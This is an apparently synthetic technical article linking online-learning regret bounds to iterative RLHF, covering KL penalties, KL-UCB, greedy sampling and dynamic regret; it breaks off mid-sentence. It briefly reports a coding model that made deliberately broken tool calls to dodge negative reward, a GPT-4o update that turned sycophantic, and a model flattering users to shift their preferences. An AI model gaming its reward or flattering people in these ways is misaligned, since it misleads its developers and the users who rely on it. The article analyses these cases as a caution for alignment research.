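# Online learning regret theory and AI alignment under shifting human feedback

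## Iterative training on human feedback as an online learning problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and further training moves the language model towards higher-scoring responses. AI developers use RLHF for alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as people intend. Many use iterative RLHF, which repeats the process in rounds. In each round, they deploy the current model, collect comparisons of its responses and retrain it.

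Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory about learners that must act before they know how good their actions are. The learner repeatedly acts, receives feedback and updates. The source of the feedback may change over time, and may even work against the learner. The theory's central measure is regret, the learner's total shortfall against a stated benchmark, and many of its main results are upper bounds on regret.

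Iterative RLHF fits this description closely enough for researchers to borrow the bounds. They want these bounds because labelers change their minds, some make mistakes or lie, and a widely used model can influence the opinions that later train it. An analysis that assumes fixed preferences no longer applies once preferences change. A regret bound may still hold, but its usefulness depends on the benchmark and on how much of the feedback the learner receives.

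### One round of training

A round starts with a batch of prompts, such as questions users have asked a chatbot. The current language model writes two responses to each prompt, which usually differ because it samples its words at random. A labeler reads both and marks the better one. The developers add these comparisons to the ones from earlier rounds and refit the reward model, a separate model that scores a response to a prompt, on all of them. They then train the language model to score well and deploy it, and the updated model writes the responses for the next round.

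Anthropic's researchers described this loop as "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models were unreliable at high scores, and they suspected that the data held too few responses good enough to earn such scores. To fill that gap, they had the best current model write the responses. They tested the idea with two training runs that used the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One run used only the original data. The other used equal parts original comparisons, comparisons from the loop, and comparisons from rejection sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the top score. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data. The loop cannot account for all of the improvement, since a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, but the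 test rules out the quantity of data as the explanation.

The pace of the rounds varies widely. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the cycle once a week. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that can release a new version of the coding model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, every five hours. The loop derives the reward from how users respond to the model's work instead of from paired comparisons.

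### The reward and the penalty

In the mathematics of RLHF a language model is a policy, written π, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). A reward function r gives each response a number for its quality. Nobody observes r directly. Labelers reveal it through their choices, and the usual assumption about those choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which response a beats response b with probability

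P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A lead of 1 in reward wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 wins 95%. Developers fit r by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the labels they received most probable. The formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons can rank two responses without showing whether either is good. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change how labelers choose, so no amount of data can reveal the constant, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

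The formula also doesn't include when a comparison was made or who made it. Suppose labelers prefer *a* to *b* by a margin of 1 for thirty rounds, then *b* to *a* by the same margin for ten. Over all forty rounds, *a* has won about 62% of the comparisons. A refit on the accumulated data still puts the reward for *a* about 0.47 above the reward for *b*, ten rounds after the preference reversed.

Training on the fitted reward alone causes trouble even when opinion stands still, because the fit is poor for responses unlike those in the data. A narrow reward can also have an absurd maximum: Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximize by avoiding answers altogether. Developers therefore penalize departure from a fixed reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it stood before RLHF. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

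J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation E is over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree and large when π often gives responses that are rare under π_ref. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Xiong and colleagues write η for β, while Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, writes η for 1/β.

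The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why π* is optimal, solve the formula for r and put the result into J. For any one prompt this gives

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The policy π appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so J reaches its maximum at π = π*. For any other policy, J is below this maximum by β·KL(π‖π*).

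To see how β affects π*, suppose the reference model gives the better of two responses a probability of 20%. If that response's reward is higher by 1, π* gives it a probability of 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so the penalized objective can only reweight responses the reference model could already produce.

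### Regret

Online learning theorists describe learning as a repeated game. In each of T rounds the learner commits to a choice x_t. A loss function ℓ_t assigns a loss to every available choice, and the learner pays ℓ_t(x_t) and receives some feedback about ℓ_t. Theorists call whatever generates the losses the adversary, even where it means no harm, because they want guarantees that hold for the worst possible sequence. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, defines regret against a comparator u, a fixed choice that the learner might have made in every round instead:

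Regret_T(u) = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u), with both sums running from t = 1 to T.

Static regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single comparator for the whole period, which can be identified only in hindsight. Without the subtraction, the total would mostly measure how hard the sequence was. If labelers dislike nearly everything, for example, even the best policy has a high loss.

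Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that Regret_T/T shrinks towards zero. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves such a bound for a learner that chooses among k options with losses between 0 and 1 and sees every option's loss after each round. With suitable tuning, its expected static regret is at most 2√(T·ln k). For two options, this bound is about 17 after 100 rounds and about 167 after 10,000, so the average per round falls from 0.17 to 0.017. In the long run, the learner does as well per round as the best fixed option, whichever that turns out to be.

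The parts of the game correspond to parts of the training loop.

| In the game | In iterative RLHF |
|---|---|
| Round t | One batch of prompts and comparisons, then retraining |
| Choice x_t | The deployed policy π_t |
| Loss ℓ_t(x_t) | The expected reward of π_t with the sign reversed, with or without the KL penalty |
| Comparator u | One policy for the whole period, such as π* |
| Feedback | The labelers' choices between responses |
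| Adversary | The labelers, and whatever changes their judgements |

The correspondence is loose in places. Many theorems assume the learner can update after every comparison. Retraining a language model is expensive, so developers update once per large batch, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) includes this batching in its definition of iterative RLHF. Researchers also measure loss differently. Regularized regret measures the shortfall in J, the reward minus the penalty. By the identity above, it stops growing only once the policy gives every response the same probability as π* does. Kang prefers to count only reward and to check only whether the learner has found the top-ranked response.

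In online learning, refitting on everything so far and then deploying whatever looks best is called follow the leader. Hartline notes that it is optimal when each round's payoffs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but it fails completely against an adversary. The adversary predicts the learner's next choice and gives that option a payoff of zero and every other option a payoff of one. The learner earns nothing, while at least one fixed option earns half the maximum or more. The same strategy defeats every deterministic learner, so a learner that may face an adversary has to randomize.

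A policy trained with a KL penalty does randomize, and the formula for π* resembles exponential weights, the method behind Hartline's bound. Exponential weights gives each option a probability that rises exponentially with its total past payoff, just as π* gives each response a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. But a total keeps growing over the rounds, while a fitted reward settles at some value, so at a fixed β an RLHF policy keeps randomizing however much data comes in.

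### Five rounds, two responses

Suppose a chatbot receives the same prompt in five rounds and can give a brief response (A) or a detailed one (B). A response has a loss of 0 if that round's labelers like it and 1 if they do not. They like only A in rounds 1 and 2, and only B in rounds 3 to 5. The learner uses a simple form of exponential weights that Hartline also uses for illustration. Each response starts with a weight of 1, which doubles whenever the labelers like the response, and the learner picks a response with probability proportional to its weight.

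| Round | Labelers like | Probability of A | Learner's expected loss | Loss of always A | Loss of always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 4/5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.80 | 3 | 2 |

The best single response is B, with a total loss of 2. The learner's static regret is therefore 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, or 0.16 per round.

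That low figure understates how badly the learner did after the labelers changed their minds. The learner needed two more rounds to get back to even odds, and it lost nearly 2 of a possible 3 in that stretch. Its static regret is still low because the benchmark, "always B", also did badly in the opening rounds. A benchmark that switched along with the labelers would have lost nothing, so the learner's regret against it is the full 2.8. This is dynamic regret, which is never smaller than static regret, as *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) notes.

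### What the learner gets to see

The learner in the example observed the loss of both responses in every round, although it gave only one. Theorists call this full information. No labeler could provide it for a real language model, because they would have to judge every response the model might have written.

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT work this way, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists them among the signals the company uses in training. A rating of one response doesn't directly show how the user would have rated another. The paired comparisons of RLHF make the problem a dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. The label doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were useless. Xiong and colleagues trace the theory of RLHF back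 to work on dueling bandits, which they describe as a simplified version of the problem. In their own version, regret counts the responses of only one of the two policies in each duel, so the other is free to try responses to gain information.

Regret bounds are much weaker when the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) quotes a bound of √(7Tk·log k) for EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm. With 1,000 options and a million rounds, this is about 220,000, compared with about 5,300 for Hartline's full-information bound. Most of the difference comes from the factor of √k, and for a language model k is the number of possible responses, which is enormous.

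Theorists usually get round this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and the response, so that a label on one response also gives information about others. Chen and colleagues present a bound for an online RLHF algorithm under this assumption. The bound grows as √(dT) and does not depend directly on the number of responses, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by β. With a largest reward of 1 and β = 0.1, that factor exceeds 160,000, and the bound is of no practical use until the rounds number in the billions.

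These bounds all concern the loss that the developers record, which may not be the loss they care about. Jackson and colleagues recount that Cursor's developers at first discarded any example in which the coding model made an invalid tool call (a malformed attempt to read a file or run a command). The model learned to avoid negative reward by making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT‑4o, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A learner could have had very low regret on either signal, which is one reason to be careful about inferring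 safety from low regret.

### How the feedback can shift

Human feedback can depart from a single fixed reward function in several ways. The preferences behind the labels may drift because labelers change their opinions or the developer hires different labelers. Some labels may be flipped through carelessness or a deliberate attack on the data. A labeler with a stake in the outcome may misreport a preference to pull the model towards what they actually want. The model may also change the preferences of the people who judge it, for instance by flattering them until they expect flattery.

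In the theory, it matters a great deal whether the learner's behaviour affects how the feedback changes. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that fixes the whole sequence of losses in advance, possibly at random, and an adaptive adversary as one that picks each round's losses when the round begins and may take the learner's earlier choices into account. A shift in public taste after a news event is oblivious, because it would have happened whichever model was in use. Users whose taste the model has shaped are adaptive, and so is a labeler who studies the latest release before deciding how to misreport. Flipped labels can be either, since a tired labeler errs regardless of what the model did earlier, while an attacker may watch the model and choose which labels to flip based on what it does.

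The distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries matters little if the learner is deterministic, because an oblivious adversary who knows the algorithm can calculate all its choices beforehand. If the learner randomizes, the adaptive adversary has an advantage because it sees the results of the learner's earlier random draws.

An adaptive adversary also makes static regret harder to interpret. As Arora and colleagues point out, static regret holds the adversary's reactions fixed, even though a different policy would have provoked different reactions. For example, if a chatbot's users have learned to reward its flattery, static regret compares it with a blunt chatbot rated by those same users, who would give the blunt one lower ratings. Policy regret compares it with a blunt chatbot that had dealt with its users from the start, and those users might have come to like plain answers.

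## What a KL penalty gains when preferences stay fixed

A learner choosing among K unrelated options with noisy rewards over T rounds cannot avoid ordinary static regret of order √(KT) on the hardest problems, even if the reward distributions never change. Regularized regret subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before measuring the shortfall, and it can grow much more slowly, roughly like log T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. Part of this gain comes from an easier benchmark, and many of the bounds contain factors that become very large when the penalty is weak.

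### Why small errors cost so little

By the earlier identity for J, a policy π falls short of the regularized optimum π* in one round by

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

Suppose the learner's estimate of the reward is r + Δ, where Δ is an error that varies from response to response. The learner deploys the best policy for this estimate. By the closed form for such policies, that policy is π* with each probability multiplied by exp(Δ/β) and the results rescaled to add up to one. Its divergence from π* is therefore

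KL(π‖π*) = E_π[Δ]/β − log E_π*[exp(Δ/β)].

Let m and v be the mean and variance of Δ under π*. When the errors are small compared with β, the first term is about m/β + v/β² and the second is about m/β + v/(2β²). The means cancel, and multiplying the remainder by β gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β).

The loss is quadratic in the error. It depends on the error's variance across responses, so an equal error on every response adds nothing to the loss. This is fortunate because such an error cannot be detected from comparisons.

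For example, suppose the reference model gives responses *a* and *b* equal probability, β is 0.5, and *a*'s reward is 0.5 higher than *b*'s. The optimal policy chooses *a* 73.1% of the time. A learner that overestimates this difference by 0.1 chooses *a* 76.9% of the time and loses about 0.0018 per round. If it overestimates the difference by 0.2, it loses about 0.0069, nearly four times as much.

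Without a KL penalty, the learner always gives the response it ranks highest. If its estimate of the reward gap between the top two responses is off by 0.1, it loses nothing as long as the ranking is still right. But if the response ranked second is actually better by just under 0.1, the learner loses almost 0.1 in every round, so the worst-case loss is proportional to the error. This happens because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. It is maximized by giving a single response probability one, and a small error can change which response the learner picks. The penalty makes the objective curved, so a small error moves the policy only slightly away from the optimum. The objective is nearly flat there, so the resulting loss is small.

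The error in an estimate based on t labels typically shrinks like 1/√t. Without a KL penalty, the losses can therefore add up like 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …. This sum grows like √T and is about 198 after 10,000 rounds. With the penalty, the losses add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like log T and is about 9.8 after 10,000 rounds.

This argument works only if preferences stay fixed, because errors shrink like 1/√t only when old and new labels reflect the same preferences. The bounds that follow from it therefore all assume a single reward function, or a single set of preference probabilities, for the whole period. They also assume realizability, meaning that the true function is among the candidates the learner can fit. In the earlier example of labelers who reverse their preference after thirty rounds, the refit still ranks the old response higher ten rounds later. With equal reference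 probabilities and β = 1, that error adds about 0.26 to the regret each round. Guarantees for changing preferences require different methods and have slower rates.

### KL-UCB and its two regimes

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved the first logarithmic bound for the standard online setting in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Most earlier analyses either treated the problem like ordinary reinforcement learning and obtained √T, or assumed that the data already covered the possible responses well. The new bound is of order d·log(NT)/β, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is their eluder dimension. The eluder dimension measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier data can still predict new data badly. The theorem covers numerical rewards, such as a mark for a correct answer, though Zhao and colleagues expect it to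 extend to comparisons.

Their algorithm, KL-UCB, relies on optimism: it gives uncertain options the benefit of the doubt so that the learner tries them. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analysed a version for K unrelated options with average rewards between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner counts how often it has tried each option *a*, written N(a), and averages the rewards it has observed for that option.
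2. It adds a bonus of √(2·log(TK/δ)/N(a)) to the average, where δ is a small failure probability chosen in advance.
3. It limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives an optimistic estimate r̂(a).
4. It gives each option a probability proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(r̂(a)/β), draws one option and observes its reward.

With four options, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the bonus is about 0.52 after an option has been tried 100 times and 0.05 after 10,000. An untried option gets the highest possible estimate, 1.

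Ji and colleagues found that the regret depends on how β compares with √(K/T):

| Strength of the penalty | Upper bound for KL-UCB | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| β ≥ √(K/T) | K·log²T/β | K·log(β²T/K)/β |
| β ≤ √(K/T) | √(KT·log T) | √(KT)/log K |

The table leaves out constants, and the upper bounds also leave out logarithms of K and 1/δ. The boundary is at about β = √(K/T) because a learner that divides T rounds evenly among K options has an error of roughly that size for each. When β is smaller, the errors are too large for the quadratic approximation, and the penalty hardly affects the problem. The two upper bounds agree at the boundary, apart from logarithms.

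A learner therefore needs at least about K/β² rounds to benefit from the logarithmic rate. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, was reported to be about 0.01 to 0.02. On rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.02 would require 2,500 rounds per option, and a language model has far too many possible responses for that.

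The proof for strong penalties follows the argument about quadratic losses. The squared error for an option is proportional to 1/N(a), so its contributions over repeated tries add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about log T. Across K options, the total is K·log T. A second factor of log T comes from the bonus, which has to be large enough in all T rounds at once. Ji and colleagues suspect that this factor would disappear from a bound on expected regret.

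Their lower bound for strong penalties uses a problem in which half the options have a reward above or below 1/2 by a small amount Δ, and the other half have a reward of exactly 1/2. Any good policy gives each option a probability of about 1/K, so the learner loses about Δ²/(βK) per round for each option it misjudges. After t rounds, no algorithm can reliably tell whether an option's reward is above or below 1/2 when Δ is about √(K/t), so it misjudges a fixed share of the K options and loses about K/(βt) in that round. Adding these losses over the rounds gives the logarithm.

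They also ran KL-UCB for a million rounds with four options and measured the highest regret over a range of reward gaps. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T after the first hundred rounds. With penalties between β = 0.2 and β = 0.002, growth slowed over time, and slowed more with stronger penalties.

### Learning without exploration bonuses

Bonuses are hard to compute for anything as complicated as a language model, so developers usually train on the fitted reward as it is. Theorists call this greedy sampling, although the resulting policy still draws its responses at random.

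In an ordinary bandit problem, greedy learning can fail even when preferences are fixed. If a good option does badly on its first try, the learner may never choose it again or discover the mistake. A KL penalty prevents this. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for the optimal policy gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under the reference model. The learner therefore keeps trying everything the reference model might produce.

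In each round of Wu and colleagues' algorithm, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference model. After a labeler compares them, the learner refits the reward to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood and deploys the optimal policy for that reward. Wu and colleagues proved that the regularized regret grows logarithmically under the Bradley–Terry model, as it does for optimistic algorithms.

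The drawback is a constant in the regret bound that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Suppose two responses have equal reference probabilities, and the learner wrongly believes that one is better by 1. At β = 1 it still chooses the other 27% of the time and soon finds its mistake. At β = 0.1 it chooses the other about once in 22,000 rounds. The theorem as stated contains a factor of exp(1/β), but the full proof gives 4·exp(2/β + 1)/β, which is about 5 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, each round adds at most 2 to the regret, so a bound with this factor is uninformative until the rounds number in the tens of billions at least.

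Greedy sampling may do much better than its bound. In simulations with six responses and β = 1, it had only slightly higher regret than methods with bonuses. But exp(2/β) is only 7.4 at β = 1, so this comparison does not test the exponential factor. Wu and colleagues also ran greedy sampling at β = 1/2 and 1/3 and found that it converged. They leave open whether the factor is necessary.

They proved a similar result for general preferences, which need not come from any reward function. If labelers prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, for example, no response is best. The target is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat on average in head-to-head comparisons after each side's KL penalty is subtracted from its score. Regret is again logarithmic in T, but the proof contains a factor of exp(9/β), which is about 10³⁹ at β = 0.1.

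*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removed the eluder dimension from the bound for greedy sampling, for both numerical rewards and comparisons. The proof for rewards relies on all candidate policies giving similar probabilities to the same responses, so data from past policies are informative about whatever the current policy might do. The squared error in round t is then about exp(2/β)/t and depends on the class of reward functions only through the logarithm of its size.

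The exponential factor remains, so neither approach has the better bound in every case. If we ignore constants and logarithms, greedy sampling has a lower bound than KL-UCB when the eluder dimension exceeds exp(2/β). This threshold is about 7 at β = 1 and about 500 million at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under strong regularization, and the optimistic KL-UCB under weak regularization.

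Optimism can also fail when the feedback consists of comparisons. Li and Yan studied VPO, an algorithm that draws both responses from its current policy and favours responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed baseline. In their example, one response has a reward of 1, two others have a reward of 0, and the baseline mostly picks the good one. If the first comparison involves only the bad responses, the learner remains uncertain how each compares with the good one, so it keeps favouring them. It then compares the bad responses with each other, which doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

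With probability at least 16%, VPO provably loses at least 1/2 per round from the second round until about round exp(r_max/β)/2, where r_max is the largest reward the learner considers possible. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this lasts about 11,000 rounds. At least for VPO, then, the exponential dependence on r_max/β is a real failure of the algorithm, not a result of loose analysis.

Li and Yan proposed comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and updating the baseline each round. Their regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is about T^0.52 at β = 0.1. In the long run, this means slower learning than a logarithmic rate, but the bound depends only polynomially on the other quantities in the model, so it can become useful much sooner.

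### Constant regret for the top-ranked response

A developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses does not need the policy to have every probability right. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, therefore studies "temperature-zero regret", the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the fitted model ranks highest.

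Kang proves that, under certain conditions, the total expected temperature-zero regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a constant, however long the algorithm runs. The true preferences must come from one fixed reward function in the class that the learner fits. That class must be compact, which rules out unbounded rewards, and its functions must be continuous. The class must also have a uniform margin, meaning that under every reward function in it, the best response to almost every prompt beats all others by at least some fixed amount.

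The margin reduces regret from logarithmic to constant. A fitted reward function can rank the wrong response first only if it differs from the true one by more than a fixed amount. The probability of so large an error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

The constant can be huge, however. For paired comparisons, the theorem's formula contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after shifting rewards to average zero under the reference model. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is more than 10³⁴.

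The margin condition is also hard for language models to meet, because they can write two versions of an answer that differ by one comma. Kang defends it by arguing that users cannot reliably notice very small differences in reward. That is a good reason to ignore mistakes between nearly equal answers, but the theorem requires that no other answer has nearly the same reward as the best one.

In simulations with six responses and β between 1/3 and 1, temperature-zero regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. Kang generated random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, which first happened on the 47th problem. The simulations illustrate the effect but don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because the class of functions that the learner fitted included one that rates all responses equally, which violates the margin condition.

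The constant bound also does not cover the responses people see during training. The learner still samples those from its randomized policy, which by design sometimes gives worse responses.

### Regularizers other than KL

Most of these proofs use the exponential formula for the optimal policy, which is specific to the KL penalty. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that a fast rate does not require the KL penalty. Their result covers any strongly convex regularizer, meaning one that curves upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic function. Examples include negative Shannon entropy, which discourages a policy from concentrating on a few responses, and the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large departures from the reference model more heavily than KL does.

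In the assumed preference model, each response has a vector φ of d known features, and the probability that *a* beats *b* depends on φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b), where Θ is a fixed unknown matrix. Swapping *a* and *b* reverses the sign of this number, so the two win probabilities add up to one. The model allows cyclic preferences, so the target is again a Nash equilibrium.

Lee and colleagues proved that a greedy policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the squared error in Θ. The reason is the same as for KL: a curved penalty keeps the solution from jumping when the estimate changes slightly. For greedy sampling, they obtained a regret bound of order

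d⁴·log²T/(β·C_min),

along with a second bound of order d²·√T/√C_min, up to logarithms, that does not depend on β. Both hold at once, so the guarantee does not break down as the penalty approaches zero.

Neither bound has an exponential factor, but the learner needs an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. The learner draws one response of each pair from this policy. C_min measures how much the policy's responses vary in the least-covered direction. It can never exceed 1/d, so with 100 features the factor d⁴/C_min is at least 10¹⁰. That is larger than exp(2/β) at β = 0.1, but it doesn't grow as β falls.

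### What the penalty costs in reward

All the results on regularized regret compare the learner with an optimum that sacrifices some reward to stay close to the reference model. To see how much, let a* be the response with the highest reward. A policy that always gives a* has a KL divergence of log(1/π_ref(a*)) from the reference model, so its regularized value is r(a*) − β·log(1/π_ref(a*)). The optimum π* has at least this value, and its expected reward is at least as high as its regularized value. In each round, therefore, π* falls short of the best response by at most

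β·log(1/π_ref(a*)).

The actual shortfall can be nearly as large as the difference in reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference model gives the best response one time in a million.

| β | Probability of the best response under π* | Reward π* loses per round | exp(2/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 1.000 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.978 | 5 × 10⁸ |
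| 0.07 | 61.5% | 0.385 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

At β = 0.1, a learner that deployed π* from the first round would have no regularized regret. Its ordinary regret would grow linearly, reaching about 9,784 out of a possible 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. Ji and colleagues warn more generally that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may not have the best possible ordinary regret. Lowering β to 0.05 nearly eliminates the loss in this example, but it raises the exponential factor in the bounds for greedy sampling from 5 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁷.

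A language model gives any particular long text a tiny probability, so the formula seems to imply a large loss. If many texts are equally good, their combined probability can replace π_ref(a*). The loss is then large only when the reference model rarely produces any response of that quality.

The two kinds of regret are related by a simple inequality:

ordinary regret ≤ regularized regret + T·β·log(1/π_ref(a*)).

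With K options and a uniform reference model, the last term is T·β·log K. A developer who wants low ordinary regret has to let β shrink as T grows, but the bound for KL-UCB rises like K/β. The two terms balance when β is about √(K/T), and their sum is then about √(KT), apart from logarithms, which is the same rate as learning without a penalty. The logarithmic bounds therefore do not show that a KL penalty helps a learner collect more reward over T rounds than the best ordinary algorithm.

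The regularized benchmark is still appropriate if developers have good reason to stay near the reference model, such as distrust of the fitted reward for unusual responses. It is a poor benchmark if the reference model has a fault that training is meant to correct. For example, if the best reply to a user is to admit an earlier mistake, and the reference model does so one time in a million, a policy can have zero regularized regret and still almost never admit the mistake.

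## Regret against a target that moves

Suppose labelers prefer response *a* to response *b* by a margin of 1 for the first half of the rounds, and *b* to *a* by the same margin for the second half. The reference model gives the two responses equal probability, and β is 0.5. In each half, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the preferred response 88% of the time. Over the whole period, though, the two responses have the same average reward, so the best fixed policy is the reference model. A developer who never trained the model would have no static regret, even though the model would fall short of the best policy for each half by about 0.22 per round.

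The same thing happens without a penalty. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which the learner picks a number x, which could stand for the level of detail in a chatbot's answers. Apart from a constant, the loss is the squared distance between x and a target, which is 0 for the first half of the T rounds and 1 for the second half. The best fixed choice, 1/2, is wrong in every round, and its total loss is T/4 higher than that of a learner that follows the target.

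Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of choices u_1, …, u_T, one for each round:

Dynamic regret = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u_t), with both sums running from t = 1 to T.

The usual comparator u_t is the best choice for round t. With a KL penalty, the comparator is the policy π*_t that maximizes round t's reward minus the penalty.

### Why change must have a limit

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret sublinear on every sequence of losses. Suppose that in each round a fair coin decides which of two responses has a loss of 1, while the other has a loss of 0. The learner chooses before the toss, so its expected loss is 1/2 per round whatever algorithm it uses. The best choice in each round has a loss of 0, so the expected dynamic regret over T rounds is T/2. Since this is an average over all sequences of tosses, the learner's regret must be at least T/2 on at least one sequence. Seeing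 both losses after each round doesn't help, because past tosses carry no information about the next one.

Over 10,000 tosses, the learner loses 5,000 on average and the better of the two fixed responses loses about 4,960. The learner's static regret is therefore only about 40, which obscures the problem, while its dynamic regret is 5,000.

Any useful bound on dynamic regret therefore has to depend on how much changes.

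### Three measures of change

Researchers use three main measures of how much the target moves. The number of switches, S, is how many times the comparator changes. The path length, P_T, is the total distance the comparator moves, Σ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖. The variation budget, V_T, is an upper limit on the total change in the losses, where each round's change is the largest change in any choice's loss since the round before.

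The measures can give completely different results. The table compares four patterns over 10,000 rounds. The first two use the squared distance from a target, with x between 0 and 1. The last two adapt examples from *Online Optimization* (Jadbabaie, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2015) and measure path length by the change in the probability of the first response.

| Pattern | Switches S | Path length P_T | Variation V_T |
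|---|---|---|---|
| The target jumps once from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The target slides steadily from 0 to 1 | 9,999 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two responses nearly tie, and a lead of 1/10,000 changes hands every round | 9,999 | 9,999 | 1 |
| The losses of both responses rise and fall together by 1/2, and the same one is always better | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

When two responses nearly tie and the better one keeps switching, a learner that ignores the switches loses at most 1 in total. The variation budget V_T measures the difficulty of this case better than the path length, which greatly overstates it. When the losses of all responses rise and fall together, the best response stays the same, but V_T is huge. Comparisons cannot reveal this shared change, so a variation budget for comparison data should exclude it.

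Counting switches gives the best bounds when change is rare and abrupt. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an algorithm that sees every loss after each round and has regret of order √n on each stretch of n rounds between switches, without knowing when the switches occur. Ignoring constant factors, its total regret with 10 switches in a million rounds is at most about 3,300. But a comparator that drifts slowly switches in every round, so the bound grows linearly with T.

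### Restarting the learner

Besbes and colleagues showed that a simple procedure turns a static guarantee into a dynamic one. The learner divides the rounds into blocks of length B and starts from scratch in each block. Its dynamic regret has two parts.

One part of the regret comes from learning within each block. An ordinary learner has static regret of order √B per block, so over T/B blocks this part totals about T/√B.

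The other part is staleness, the gap in total loss between the best fixed choice for a block and the best choice for each of its rounds. Let v be the total variation within a block. Take the choice that was best in the block's first round. Later in the block, its loss can have risen by at most v, and any other choice's loss can have fallen by at most v, so its loss is never more than 2v above the current best. Over B rounds, the excess is at most 2Bv, and the best fixed choice does at least as well. Summed over all blocks, staleness adds at most 2B·V_T to the regret.

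Without the constants, the bound is

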